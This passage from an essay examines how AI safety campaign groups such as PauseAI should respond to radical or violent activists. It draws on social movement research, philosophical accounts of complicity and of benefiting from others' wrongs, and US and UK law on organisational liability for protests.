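Of these cases, Salvi's attack is the most similar to the attack on Altman's home. In both, a man on the margins of a mostly peaceful movement attacked, or allegedly attacked, people whom some campaigners had described as killers, and the movement's leaders had no control over him. But AI safety has no equivalent of a cardinal who could stop most of a city's protests by asking. A moratorium on marches would also remove the outlet that PauseAI believes they provide, whereas most Catholics who stopped attending vigils still had a parish.

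A private dialogue would be easier to copy. Campaigners and staff at AI companies could meet even if they agreed only that they want nobody hurt. Elmore thinks it is wrong to work for those companies and would presumably see such meetings as selling out. Some anti-abortion activists said much the same about the Boston dialogue.

### Texas women and legislators

In *Are You One of Those Women?*, McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015) examined the campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment to the Texas constitution from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. Its activists lobbied legislators, as PauseAI US does. The researchers conclude that conflict between women's groups helped, because one group distanced itself from another to win politicians' support, and this gave it access to politicians that it had largely lacked.

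McCammon and colleagues therefore support the claim that an open quarrel can strengthen the contrast between moderates and radicals. The radicals in Texas were not blocking doors or attacking anyone, so their reputation posed less risk to the moderates than Stop AI's might. Texas voters approved the state amendment in November 1972, the same year Congress sent a national Equal Rights Amendment to the states with large majorities in both houses. A campaign that had sought the same thing since the 1950s was likely to do well that year with or without the quarrel.

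### When violence helps moderates bargain

Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, studied much more dangerous radicals. Their dataset covers 109 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants and a drastic demand, such as independence or the fall of a government. They classed terrorism as systematic in any year when groups with the same goals as a campaign carried out at least three attacks.

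Their argument resembles the earlier one about companies and blockades, but with a government in place of the company. A government that fears a wider conflict has a reason to make a deal with moderates, but only if the moderates can stop their supporters from drifting to the terrorists afterwards. Belgioioso and colleagues expected campaigns with one central leadership and clear lines of authority to be better at preventing this.

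Neither terrorism nor central leadership made much difference when they looked at each separately. Campaigns won substantial gains in 46 per cent of the years with systematic terrorism and 36 per cent of the years without it. The figures were 40 per cent with central leadership and 37 per cent without. The combination mattered much more. Their statistical model gives roughly

P = Φ(−0.345 + 0.087T − 0.450L + 1.706TL),

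where T is 1 if there is systematic terrorism and 0 if not, L is 1 if the campaign has a central leadership and 0 if not, and Φ converts the total into a probability using the normal bell curve. The starting value of −0.345 is an illustrative choice that gives a campaign with neither feature a 36 per cent chance of gains in a year. The other numbers are their estimates, holding things such as the campaign's size and the level of repression constant.

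| Campaign | Approximate chance of substantial gains in a year |
|---|---|
| No terrorism, no central leadership | 36% |
| Terrorism only | 40% |
| Central leadership only | 21% |
| Both | 84% |

The last figure is very uncertain. Even with the other estimates fixed, the margin of error on the combined effect means the chance could be anywhere from about 46 to 98 per cent. Fewer than a third of the campaign-years had terrorism and fewer than a third had central leadership, so few can have had both. Riots, and violent flanks in general, showed no such benefit.

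Albania shows how the argument works and where it is weak. In late 1990, crowds there lynched police officers and attacked public buildings. The new opposition party denounced "hooligans and provocateurs" and asked for peaceful talks, and the Communist leader Ramiz Alia promised multi-party elections. But this violence looks more like rioting than organised terrorism, and rioting did not help campaigns in the statistical results. Communist governments were also falling across Eastern Europe, which may have influenced Alia's decision.

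In Thailand, Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra called an early election in February 2006 after large peaceful rallies and a few attacks, and said that ill-intentioned people were trying to turn the protests violent. The protest leader had repeatedly told his followers to stay peaceful. The army overthrew Thaksin seven months later, so his concession is a poor example of a government settling with moderates.

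In Sri Lanka, by contrast, the moderate Tamil parties were badly organised and failed to isolate the militants who wanted an independent state. By the late 1970s the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam were taking over the movement, and a civil war followed. The Tigers murdered the most prominent moderate Tamil leader, Appapillai Amirthalingam, in 1989, and the war ended with their defeat in 2009. Publicly condemning the militants would not have saved the moderates unless they could also keep their supporters.

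Belgioioso and colleagues say that moderates who tolerate violence, or seem to, often lose legitimacy. They did not test this, because they measured how campaigns were organised, not what the campaigns said about the violence. They also found no case of mainstream organisations colluding with terrorists, although they note that leaders have strong reasons to hide such ties. In a shorter article, *Hierarchy and Central Leadership Help Nonviolent Campaigns Prevail When Fringe Terrorism Occurs*, they call fringe terrorism a clear risk that often undermines campaigns.

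Other researchers are more pessimistic. According to Belgioioso and colleagues, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that fringe violence is generally associated with lower participation in nonviolent campaigns. *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015), which used part of the same dataset, found that radical flanks made state repression more likely and more severe, and linked them to lower turnout afterwards.

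Almost none of this applies to AI safety. The campaigns were mostly against undemocratic governments that feared civil war, while PauseAI lobbies elected legislators who face no such threat. The point about organisation is the most likely to apply. AI safety has no central leadership that could promise officials it would keep people away from violence. PauseAI could not even get PauseAI US to follow its rules about personal criticism.

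### Does isolation make radicals more dangerous?

Opponents of disavowal worry that radicals driven out by moderates will associate only with each other. *Social Movements, Political Violence, and the State* (1995), by the political scientist Donatella della Porta, gives the fullest account of how this can happen. It compares Italy and West Germany from the 1960s to the 1980s and draws on the life stories of former militants.

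She describes a gradual process. Protesters and police fought, and each side learned to expect violence from the other. As the mass protests declined, small factions competed for the remaining activists, and some of them took up arms. Once a group went underground, its members depended on one another for money, shelter and friendship. They heard few outside opinions and judged events by beliefs that nobody around them questioned. Their attacks increasingly served the survival of the group.

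This is a serious warning, but moderates caused only part of the militants' isolation. Militants went underground mainly because the police were looking for them, and hiding cut them off far more thoroughly than any statement could. Stop AI's members hold public meetings and talk to reporters, so they would still have plenty of other people to talk to if PauseAI denounced them.

In West Germany, moderates expelled a radical group that later had violent offshoots. In 1961 the Social Democratic Party ruled that its members could not belong to the Socialist German Student League, which had once been its own student organisation. The League moved further left and led the student protests of 1967 and 1968. Horst Mahler, who helped found the armed Red Army Faction in 1970, had lost his party membership for belonging to the League. Staying under party discipline might have kept some of these students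 closer to ordinary politics. But thousands of League members never joined an armed group, and much else happened in the nine years between the expulsion and the first attacks, including a policeman's killing of an unarmed student in 1967.

Italy also had a case in which moderates condemned violent radicals and helped the police. In 1978 Guido Rossa, a Communist union delegate at a steelworks in Genoa, reported a colleague who was distributing leaflets for the Red Brigades, an armed left-wing group. The Red Brigades shot him dead in January 1979. An enormous crowd attended his funeral, and the Red Brigades lost much of the sympathy they still had in the factories.

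Belgioioso and colleagues quote a 1978 Red Brigades document that explains why this mattered. The group wanted a war with the state and expected the state's reaction to mobilise people on its side. If the factory workers it hoped to recruit came to despise it, it could go on killing but could not grow. Unions and the Communist Party could talk to those workers, even though they could not talk the Red Brigades out of violence.

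Italian courts later reduced the sentences of militants who cooperated, and a 1987 law extended reductions to those who renounced the armed struggle without informing on anyone. Many militants renounced it on those terms. People who leave a violent group need to believe they can still have a life outside it, so moderates have a reason to condemn acts of violence without telling everyone near the group that they are beyond forgiveness. For the same reason, Stop AI's message to Kirchner, which said he had not yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from, makes more sense than some of its critics allowed.

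The historical cases suggest that condemnation rarely reforms committed radicals or creates new ones. SNCC and the WSPU continued in the direction they were already going. Condemnation is more likely to influence people whose help the radicals need, such as recruits, donors and hosts. The danger della Porta describes comes from moderates and radicals losing all contact, but a moderate group can publicly condemn a blockade while its members keep talking to the blockaders.

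### Why the cases can't settle causation

Moderate groups are usually already in trouble when they disown radicals. Civil-rights leaders published "Crisis and Commitment" after a summer of riots and the Senate's failure to pass that year's civil-rights bill. The CIO acted after the Taft-Hartley Act, and Cardinal Law acted after two murders. A group's later decline may therefore be due to the original trouble, and a recovery might have happened anyway, because groups tend to act at their lowest point and things often improve from there.

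Backlash against a movement may also have little to do with its radicals. In a speech in April 1967, King said that Californians had voted down a fair housing law before anyone shouted "Black Power" and before the Watts riot. He suggested that the slogan and the riots might be consequences of the white backlash and not its cause. If he was right, moderates who disowned Black Power did not address the cause of the backlash, and white opponents of integration would have found another reason to resist them.

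A better test would compare two similar groups in the same crisis, one of which disowned the radicals while the other kept quiet. A few pairs in the sources come close. Wilkins signed the October 1966 statement and King did not. But King came out against the Vietnam War six months later and lost much of his support in Washington, so comparing their later fortunes would mostly measure the effect of the war. Law called for a moratorium and O'Connor refused, but the murders had happened in Law's city.

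Groups that quietly ignored their radicals also left fewer records than groups that disowned them in statements or newspaper advertisements, so studies of distancing may miss groups that stayed silent and prospered. Olzak and Ryo complain in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement* that sociologists often assert, but rarely test, even the broader claim that a range of organisations helps a movement.

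AI safety could produce better evidence than any of these movements, because its groups are small, their disputes are recent and PauseAI publishes its weekly sign-ups. If one national chapter condemned a blockade and another stayed silent, researchers could compare sign-ups, donations and meetings with legislators in the two countries before and after. The researchers would need to agree on the measures beforehand, and the chapters would have to choose their responses without regard to how much trouble they were in, ideally by drawing lots.

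## Is it wrong to benefit from disruption one disowns?

A moderate group that condemns a blockade and then gains from it can look hypocritical. If activists block OpenAI's doors and reporters call PauseAI for comment, PauseAI gets publicity from an act its own rules forbid. Whether it has done anything wrong depends on how the publicity came about.

A moderate group gains by accident if it did not know about a blockade beforehand. It may also privately welcome the gain. It plans around the disruption if it hears that a blockade is coming and schedules a report for the same week. It arranges the disruption if it asks the blockaders to choose a particular company or date. Critics who call moderates hypocrites often treat these cases as the same.

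### What counts as complicity

Chiara Lepora of Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin wrote about complicity partly with aid agencies in mind. These agencies sometimes can't feed people without also supplying a warlord. Their précis, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), describes complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or at least potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits.

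Lepora and Goodin set three minimum conditions for complicity. The person's contribution must not be involuntary or accidental. She must also know, or be at fault for not knowing, both that she is contributing and that the other person's act is wrong. She doesn't have to want the wrong to succeed or join in it. A householder who gives money to the Boy Scouts, for example, contributes to their project without becoming a Scout.

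The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz's Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, makes people accountable for what others do when they "intentionally participate in the wrong they do or harm they cause". It applies regardless of how much difference each person makes. Participating means doing one's part towards a shared goal, as when one friend buys the wine for a picnic and another buys the cheese. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* applies this to the bombing of Dresden. Perhaps no single participant changed how many people died, but each still has a moral connection to the deaths that calls for regret and self-scrutiny.

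The tests can give different results. Suppose a moderate group rents its van to Stop AI only for the money, knowing the van will carry chains to OpenAI's offices. Lepora and Goodin would call that complicity. Kutz's principle applies less clearly, because the group isn't trying to do its part in a blockade. But Kutz does count an engineer as a participant if the engineer keeps designing parts for a company despite having reason to believe the company puts them in land mines. A group that rented Stop AI the van every month would probably count as a participant too.

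A group that gains by accident passes both tests, since it neither contributed nor took part. So does a group whose director is pleased but keeps it to herself. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, argues that someone can become an accomplice by encouraging a crime or by holding help in reserve, such as a spare set of burglary tools, even if the crime would have happened anyway. If the blockaders hear about the toast and take it as approval, the director has encouraged them.

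Silence about an ally's wrongdoing is harder to classify. Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, defines connivance as tacit assent to a wrong, and counts it as complicity if the wrongdoers offend again because they know that nobody will report them. Stop AI blocks doors in public and expects the police to come, so PauseAI's silence barely helps it. A group that kept quiet about a planned arson, however, would be giving the arsonist the secrecy he needs.

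A group that arranges a blockade is more than complicit in it. Lepora and Goodin call people who commit a wrong together co-principals and hold each fully responsible. Staying away on the day of the blockade changes little. In Reagle's example, someone who helps plan a robbery and then backs out is still a co-principal in the conspiracy and complicit in the robbery.

Much also depends on how one describes the shared goal. If it is described broadly as preventing a disaster caused by AI, which PauseAI and Stop AI both want, a hostile critic could say that each is doing its part in one campaign. Everyone in a cause would then answer for everything that anyone did for it, including the attack on Altman's home. Kutz's principle works only if the goal is specific enough to include the wrong, such as keeping OpenAI's staff out of their building. Pauer-Studer makes clear the opposite worry, that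 people under suspicion will choose whatever description flatters them.

Reagle gives Lepora and Goodin's account of blame as a formula, which with shorter symbols is

B = (R × W × C) + (R × S).

R is how freely and knowingly the person acts, W is how bad the wrong is, C is how much she contributes, and S is how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group freely tells activists when a company's executives will be in the building, knowing how they will use the information. R is 1, and C might be 0.2. W is 1 for a blockade, 10 for smashed windows and 100 for an attack on a person. If the group wants none of these, S is 0 and its blame is 0.2, 2 or 20. If it wants them to happen and S is 0.5, its blame rises to 0.7, 2.5 or 20.5.

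Most of the blame for the blockade now comes from wanting it. But the formula can't be quite right, because it adds the same 0.5 for wanting a door blocked as for wanting someone hurt. Its first half is more useful because it shows why a tip that hardly matters before a sit-in can be seriously wrong before an assault.

### What a group may keep

Philosophers also argue about people who gained from a wrong they did not contribute to. In *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, Goodin and Barry imagine that your father bribed an official to get you into Harvard, and that you find the cancelled cheque when you are 50. They argue that you did nothing wrong by going, but that you would do wrong by keeping the benefit once you know. They say you should pay its cash value to the applicant who lost the place, if you can find him. They also say you should take reasonable steps to find out whether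 your good fortune came from a wrong.

This duty doesn't cover everything that follows from a wrong. In another of their examples, someone flies a plane into a building, and you shelter from the smoke in a bar, where you meet the business partner who makes you rich. You would be poorer without the attack, but your fortune is incidental to it because nothing the victims lost has passed to you.

Most of what moderates gain from a blockade is incidental in this sense. When OpenAI's employees lose a morning's work and PauseAI gets a call from a reporter, PauseAI hasn't gained anything that the employees lost. But if a company makes a concession only to end a blockade, such as publishing its safety tests, the moderates who negotiated the deal have something that the blockaders extracted from the company. Goodin and Barry's view suggests that the moderates should give it back, unless the company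 already owed the public those tests, as many campaigners would say it did.

In *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, the political theorist Daniel Butt argues that people can acquire obligations "to lessen or rectify the effects of wrongdoing" by benefiting from it involuntarily, though he doesn't claim that they always do. In his main example, an enemy of your neighbour swaps a note, so that the gardener she has paid £1,000 trims your hedge into a peacock instead of hers. You had meant to order exactly that and have the money ready. Butt thinks you should give her the money, but reports that audiences split sharply over the case.

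Butt bases the duty on consistency. If bullies steal a child's ball and throw it into your garden, and you say they were wrong to take it but refuse to give it back, you don't seem to mean what you said. This criticism applies more strongly to a group that has condemned a blockade than to one that has said nothing, so disavowal makes it less comfortable to keep the gains. However, Butt asks people to reduce the harm, and if PauseAI refused an interview, that wouldn't help the people the blockade delayed.

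Wanting to benefit from disruption raises a separate problem. In *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, Unterreiner discusses a scene from the film *Thank You for Smoking* where a tobacco lobbyist accuses an anti-smoking campaigner of profiting from cancer deaths. The campaigner's budget does grow when more people die, but it seems absurd to make him give it up. Unterreiner then imagines that the campaigner's public conduct stays the same, but a reporter finds his diary, in which he celebrates the rising death toll because donations will pay for his holiday. Unterreiner thinks this campaigner owes the victims something because he aims mainly to enrich himself, while a sincere campaigner owes them nothing.

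One could reply that the diary shows that the man was bad, not that he acted wrongly. The test would also be hard to apply to the director of an AI safety group, since the same donations pay for lobbying and for her salary, and she may not know which of these makes her welcome the money. Still, she can ask herself whether she would be relieved or disappointed if the activists called off their next blockade.

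Planning around disruption comes closer to acting on that wish. In *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing*, Goodin and Pasternak (2016) argue that even people who can't avoid a benefit do wrong if they act on certain intentions to profit from the wrong. According to Unterreiner, Pasternak's earlier work goes further and holds that people who could have refused a benefit may owe the victims more than they gained. Unterreiner thinks this is too broad, because it would condemn newspapers whose sales rise when they criticise an unjust president.

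AI safety groups could sensibly draw the line at plans that need the disruption to happen. A press officer who drafts answers in case of a blockade would be happy never to use them. If she books a hall and invites the press because she expects a blockade, her plan depends on it, and her group has a reason not to discourage it.

Sometimes the radicals intend the moderates to benefit. Tom Parr thinks this gives the moderates an extra reason to refuse, because accepting would complete the wrongdoer's plan. Goodin and Barry disagree, arguing that being the intended beneficiary of a wrong doesn't make someone guilty. On either view, the question arises only if the radicals did something wrong. Malcolm X hoped his speech in Selma would help King, but giving a speech wasn't wrong, so King had no reason to refuse the help.

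### Blockades, broken windows and attacks on people

The judgements below assume that the disruption is at least somewhat wrong. They follow from applying these tests, and the philosophers might dispute some of them.

| What the moderate group does | Peaceful blockade | Property damage | Violence against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by accident | No wrong. It may answer the reporters. | No wrong, but it should give up anything that came out of the owner's loss. | No wrong in receiving attention, but it shouldn't use the attack to raise money or press demands. |
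| Welcomes the gain in private | A minor fault, and inconsistent if it has said that it regrets the blockade. | A more serious fault, because somebody has to pay for the repairs. | A grave fault that could also make it slow to warn the police. |
| Plans around it | Acceptable if the plan works without the blockade. | Wrong, unless it plans to limit the damage. | Wrong, unless it plans to protect people. It must report what it knows. |
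| Arranges it | It shares full responsibility for the blockade. | It shares full responsibility for the damage. | It is as guilty as the attackers. |

The reason not to exploit an accidental gain from violence is that doing so could encourage more attacks. Giving up the attention wouldn't heal anyone already hurt, but if an assault on an executive visibly wins meetings for his critics, the next person considering one has some evidence that it works. A moderate group should therefore avoid citing an attack as a reason for officials to meet with it.

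A moderate group shouldn't go quiet after an attack. If every group cancelled its work in response, one violent stranger could stop a lawful campaign. The reasonable course is to keep existing appointments and continue making the same arguments.

### If the blockade is justified

Stop AI's members would reject the assumption behind the table, and some philosophers would support them. Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in danger, can also require people to break it, and that justified resistance doesn't always have to be civil.

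If a particular blockade is justified, a moderate group that benefits from it is not complicit in a wrong, and its gains are not tainted. If the group condemned the blockade, however, it would be blaming people for doing the right thing, possibly while they were in jail for it. It would also be free-riding, since it would benefit from their sacrifice while making that sacrifice greater. It could still decline to join them, because a movement can need lobbyists as well as blockaders.

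It is much harder to show that anyone has a duty to blockade an AI company. Butt describes a strict duty of rescue, which applies when a bystander could save someone from imminent death without any burden and with no other moral reason against it. A blockade burdens employees, nobody knows how close the danger is, and closing one office for a morning doesn't save anyone by itself. The duties Delmas describes are less strict, so they might at least permit a blockade. That would depend on how likely the blockade was to reduce the danger, which the campaigners disagree about.

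King's defence of law-breaking doesn't easily apply to AI protests either. He argued that people may break unjust laws, and that even a fair-looking rule about parade permits becomes unjust when a city uses it to preserve segregation. Activists who chain OpenAI's doors shut break trespass laws to protest the company's AI development, not because they object to those laws.

A group that hasn't decided whether disruption is wrong can say so. It can announce that its own members obey the law and decline to judge others who break it. That would be more honest than a condemnation it doubts, even if a legislator would prefer the condemnation.

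### King's warning

Like any moderate with frightening allies, King also had to decide what he could properly say about them. In *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), he replied to eight clergymen who had deplored the demonstrations in Birmingham. He wrote that they hadn't shown a similar concern for the conditions behind the protests, and that the city's white leaders had left Black residents "with no alternative".

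He then described himself as standing between Black people who had grown complacent and nationalists who had come close to advocating violence. If white Americans rejected the nonviolent movement, he predicted, millions of Black people would turn to the nationalists out of despair, and a racial nightmare would follow. He said this was a fact of history, not a threat.

King was right that his prediction wasn't a threat. He believed it. He made it openly, in a letter that the nationalists could also read, and criticised them in the same passage. He neither controlled nor helped them. He was already working to keep people nonviolent, and didn't say he would stop if the clergymen refused to support him. A speaker who fails any of these conditions may be making a threat in the form of a prediction.

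King also admitted to applying deliberate pressure. He wrote in the letter that the demonstrators wanted to create enough tension to force the city to negotiate, and that they had postponed their protests to avoid interfering with a mayoral election. He took responsibility for this disruption, which he could call off, and limited his predictions to people he didn't control.

An AI safety lobbyist might tell a legislator that frightened people will do desperate things if Congress ignores them. PauseAI made a similar argument in April, saying that without organised groups such people would act alone. The lobbyist's statement is a fair warning if she believes it and is trying to prevent those acts. It becomes a threat if she adds that once a bill passes she might be able to calm the blockaders, because she is then offering to restrain them in exchange for the bill.

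Even an honest warning can frighten an official into agreeing, and the lobbyist knows that. She can reduce the pressure by giving the warning once, with whatever evidence she has, and then arguing for the bill on its merits. Anyone in Birmingham could see the injustice King described, but a legislator who doubts that AI is dangerous will hear mostly the warning about desperate people.

### When a disavowal is a lie

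On the usual definition, someone lies when they state what they believe is false in order to make others believe it. So a group that sincerely thinks blockades are wrong isn't lying when it says so, even if it speaks up only because a donor is listening. It would be lying if its leaders privately approved of the blockade.

The director of a moderate group may think a blockade was wrong and still be glad of the attention it brought, just as a person can be glad to have been born even though their parents met through someone's misdeed. She can truthfully say "we think this was wrong", but she would be lying if she said "we wish it hadn't happened".

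Statements of non-affiliation mislead more easily because they can be literally true. A group could say that it has "no formal relationship" with the blockaders while its staff speak to them every week. Its leader could also tell her staff never to mention the blockaders' plans to her, so that she can later truthfully deny knowing about them. But Lepora and Goodin's conditions for complicity include ignorance for which a person is at fault, so she would still be complicit in anything her staff contributed.

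Kutz thinks that people's conduct often shows that such denials are false. In one of his examples, Miriam, a pacifist who does research funded by the US Defense Department, says that she only works in the lab. He argues that her work makes no sense without the department's goals. Pauer-Studer replies that people are very good at deceiving themselves, so the test should be whether the person's account is coherent given the organisation's rules and aims, not whether the person can believe it. PauseAI US does well on that test, since it lost organisers over its rule against law-breaking. A group that praised blockaders at its own events but condemned them when speaking to reporters would fail it.

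A false disavowal wrongs officials, the public and the radicals themselves. Officials use it to decide whom to let into the building and whose advice to trust, and members of the public may donate or join because of it. Radicals face the penalties, and the people who now denounce them may have encouraged them in private. Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking OpenAI's entrance. If a moderate leader had urged her on in private and condemned her in public, the leader would have faced no penalty, and the prosecutor could have quoted the condemnation.

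Suppose the radicals agree to this beforehand because they also think a public quarrel would help the cause. They haven't been deceived, but the officials have, and the radicals can't consent on the officials' behalf. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might reply that a small lie is easily justified if it helps prevent that. But the lie would damage the moderates' credibility, which is what they offer officials. Few legislators can check whether advanced AI is dangerous, so they have to rely on the honesty of the people telling them, and a group that lies about its allies to help the cause might also exaggerate the danger. Losing that credibility would be serious even if deniability had some bargaining value.

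### A meeting after a blockade

Imagine a policy institute that has asked a senator's office for a meeting three times without success. On Monday activists chain the doors of an AI company for four hours. The institute, which has had no contact with them, publishes a statement calling the blockade wrong and dangerous. On Thursday an aide to the senator calls the institute. She says reporters have been asking the senator about the protest and he would like to hear from "someone sensible".

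The institute may accept the invitation. It didn't contribute to or take part in the blockade, so it isn't complicit by either test. The meeting probably wouldn't have happened without the blockade, but what the employees lost on Monday hasn't passed to the institute. Refusing wouldn't help them either, so Butt's duty of repair gives the institute no reason to refuse. The institute also can't be sure what caused the invitation. Goodin and Barry suggest that someone who is 30 per cent sure that a $100,000 benefit came from a wrong could give up $30,000, but a meeting can't be divided that way.

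However, a meeting does use up the senator's time, which is limited like the place at Harvard. If the aide cancelled a union's appointment to make room, the institute could offer to share the hour. The senator was free to choose his visitors and the union had no right to the slot, so sharing it would be generous but not required.

How the institute behaves at the meeting matters more. If the senator asks whether the blockade got them the meeting, the director should say that it probably did. If he asks whether there will be more blockades, she can say that she expects so and has no influence over them. She shouldn't raise the subject to worry him. She should repeat Monday's criticism without softening it out of gratitude or sharpening it to please him. The activists aren't there to speak for themselves, so she should describe their reasons fairly if he asks about them.

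The answer would change if some details were different. If a guard had broken his arm in the blockade, Butt's principle would give the institute a reason to help him, and it could at least raise his case with the senator. If the director had told the activists which day to come, she should decline the meeting or tell the aide what she did, because the senator thinks she had no part in the blockade. If the aide made the meeting conditional on the institute calling the activists terrorists, the director should refuse, since she doesn't believe they are.

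The hardest case comes a few months later, when the institute has noticed that the senator's office calls after every blockade, and a colleague suggests holding back the next report until the activists return. Waiting would be legal, and the institute could still truthfully say that it has no contact with the activists. But it would be counting on an act it publicly calls wrong, and it would lose something if its own criticism persuaded the activists to stop, so it should publish the report when it is ready.

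## What the law and funders make of ties to radicals

An American court would not hold the policy institute in that example responsible for the blockade, because the institute had no contact with the blockaders. Its private feelings about the publicity would hardly matter, since courts look mainly at what a group's leaders and agents did to bring about an unlawful act. Funders can be stricter and turn away a group that has broken no law, and they seldom have to explain why.

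### The Claiborne County boycott

The leading American case is NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co., which the Supreme Court decided in 1982. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white-owned shops after officials and merchants failed to meet their demands for equal treatment. Volunteers stood outside the shops and wrote down the names of Black customers, which activists read aloud at meetings. Some people attacked those who broke the boycott, and shots were fired at a house. Charles Evers, who led the NAACP's work in the state, told a crowd that boycott-breakers would have their necks broken. The merchants sued, and a state judge ordered the NAACP, Evers and many others to pay about $1.25 million.

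The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that the peaceful part of the boycott was protected political activity and that the merchants could recover only losses caused by violence or threats of violence. Belonging to a group whose other members commit violence makes a person liable only if the group itself has unlawful goals and the person specifically intends to further them.

Evers would have been liable if he had authorised, directed or ratified specific unlawful acts. The NAACP would have been liable if it had known of such acts and ratified them, or if someone had committed them with its actual or apparent authority. The justices found no evidence of any of this. They treated even Evers's threats as protected speech, though they said violence soon after the speech would have raised a serious question about his liability.

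By this reasoning, the accused man's posts on PauseAI's chat server do not by themselves make the group liable for the attack on Altman's home. Nobody has produced evidence that PauseAI asked him to attack anyone, and it condemned the attack as soon as it could.

Apparent authority is a bigger concern for groups with similar names. It exists when an organisation's own conduct leads outsiders to reasonably believe that someone is acting for it. In another 1982 case, the Supreme Court held an engineers' association liable for what its volunteers did with apparent authority. PauseAI's website used to present PauseAI US as one of its national organisations, so the September break probably reduced PauseAI's legal risk, though only a little because PauseAI US obeys the law.

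### Blocked roads and a pipeline

Later cases have tested how far the protection extends when a protest leader does organise something unlawful. In July 2016 DeRay Mckesson, a Black Lives Matter activist, took part in a protest on a highway in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, where someone threw a hard object that badly injured a police officer. The officer sued Mckesson, arguing that he had negligently organised an illegal road blockade and should have foreseen that it would turn violent. The officer did not claim that Mckesson had thrown the object or told anyone to.

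A federal appeals court allowed the officer's claim against Mckesson. In 2020 the Supreme Court set that decision aside so that Louisiana's courts could first decide whether state law permitted such a suit. They said it did, and the appeals court allowed the claim again in 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the refusal expressed no view on the merits, and she pointed lower courts to a newer ruling that negligence is not enough to punish someone for making threats. A district judge ruled for Mckesson that July, and the officer appealed.

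The appeals court's theory would worry Stop AI much more than PauseAI, because it depends on a leader directing an unlawful blockade. It also binds federal courts only in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, while most of the AI company offices that campaigners have blocked are in California. A moderate group that co-hosts a permitted march has a much lower risk of liability, though the risk would rise if its organisers knew that some marchers planned to break away and block a road, and helped them do it.

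The case against Greenpeace worries campaigners more because of the sums involved. In 2016 and 2017 thousands of people joined protests, led by the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in North Dakota. The company behind the pipeline, Energy Transfer, accused Greenpeace of training and equipping protesters who trespassed and damaged property, and of spreading false claims about the project. Greenpeace said it had played a minor part in a movement led by Native Americans. A federal judge dismissed Energy Transfer's racketeering suit in 2019, so the company sued again in state court.

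In March 2025 a jury ordered three Greenpeace organisations to pay more than $660 million. The judge cut this to about $345 million that October. In February 2026 he said he would order Greenpeace to pay the reduced sum, and Greenpeace said it would seek a new trial and appeal if necessary. Greenpeace International had also sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands, under European rules meant to deter abusive lawsuits against campaigners.

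A jury's verdict in one state doesn't bind other courts, and the Greenpeace case was partly about defamation, which is a separate matter from liability for other people's acts. Greenpeace International says it only signed a letter with more than 500 other organisations. Still, an established organisation was sued over protests it said it did not lead, and spent years defending itself. A small AI safety group could go bankrupt long before an appeals court ruled in its favour.

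### Which ties create liability

The table gives the usual position in the United States. State laws differ, and the details of a case can change the answer.

| What the moderate group does | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about a blockade | Very low | A group generally has no duty to denounce strangers. |
| Praises a past blockade | Low | Praise is usually protected speech. |
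| Urges a crowd to block a door now | Substantial | This may be incitement, or may amount to directing the act. |
| Provides chains, training or money, knowing their purpose | High | This may be aiding an unlawful act. |
| Agrees on a date and target with the blockaders | High | This may be a conspiracy, even if the group stays away. |
| Condemns the blockade, having had no part in it | Very low | Condemnation is evidence that the group did not ratify it. |
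| Condemns the blockade after helping to plan it | High | The statement doesn't undo the agreement. |

In ordinary agency law, a person can ratify an act only if whoever did it was acting, or claimed to be acting, on that person's behalf. A group therefore does not ratify a blockade just by benefiting from it and praising it. Stop AI's members blockade offices in Stop AI's name, so if PauseAI praised them, it would break its own rules but would not make the blockade its own act. Stop AI's leaders take a greater legal risk by praising a member who goes too far, because the member may have been acting for them.

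Staying silent about radicals' actions is similarly safe. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul terrorist attack argued that social media companies had aided the Islamic State by letting it use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. A moderate group that only fails to criticise a blockade does far less than those companies did.

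Agreeing to commit a crime together is much riskier. Under a federal rule dating from 1946, a conspirator can be guilty of crimes that the others commit to further the plan, if those crimes were reasonably foreseeable. Suppose a moderate group's director agrees with activists to block a company's doors, and one of them shoves a guard aside to keep the doors shut. In a jurisdiction that applies the rule, a prosecutor could charge the director with the assault as well. She could have avoided responsibility for later crimes by withdrawing beforehand, which usually means telling the other conspirators or the police, but a press release the day after the assault would be too late.

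Tax law adds a risk even when law-breaking is peaceful. In 1975 the US tax authority ruled that an antiwar group whose main activity was sponsoring nonviolent protests, where it urged people to break local laws, did not qualify for tax exemption. An American charity that secretly organised blockades could therefore lose the status that lets donors deduct their gifts, even if nobody won a lawsuit against it.

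Together, these rules give a moderate group a strong reason not to coordinate with law-breakers but very little reason to denounce them. A group with no ties is already safe, and a denunciation makes it only slightly safer. A careless denunciation could also get the group sued for defamation if it falsely accuses someone of a crime.

### Where support itself is a crime

Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, the government can ban, or "proscribe", an organisation it believes is concerned in terrorism. Belonging to a banned organisation or inviting support for it is a crime. Since 2019 it has also been a crime to express an opinion supporting a banned organisation while being reckless about whether this will encourage others to support it. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The Act's definition of terrorism includes serious damage to property for a political cause, if the aim is to influence the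 government or intimidate the public.

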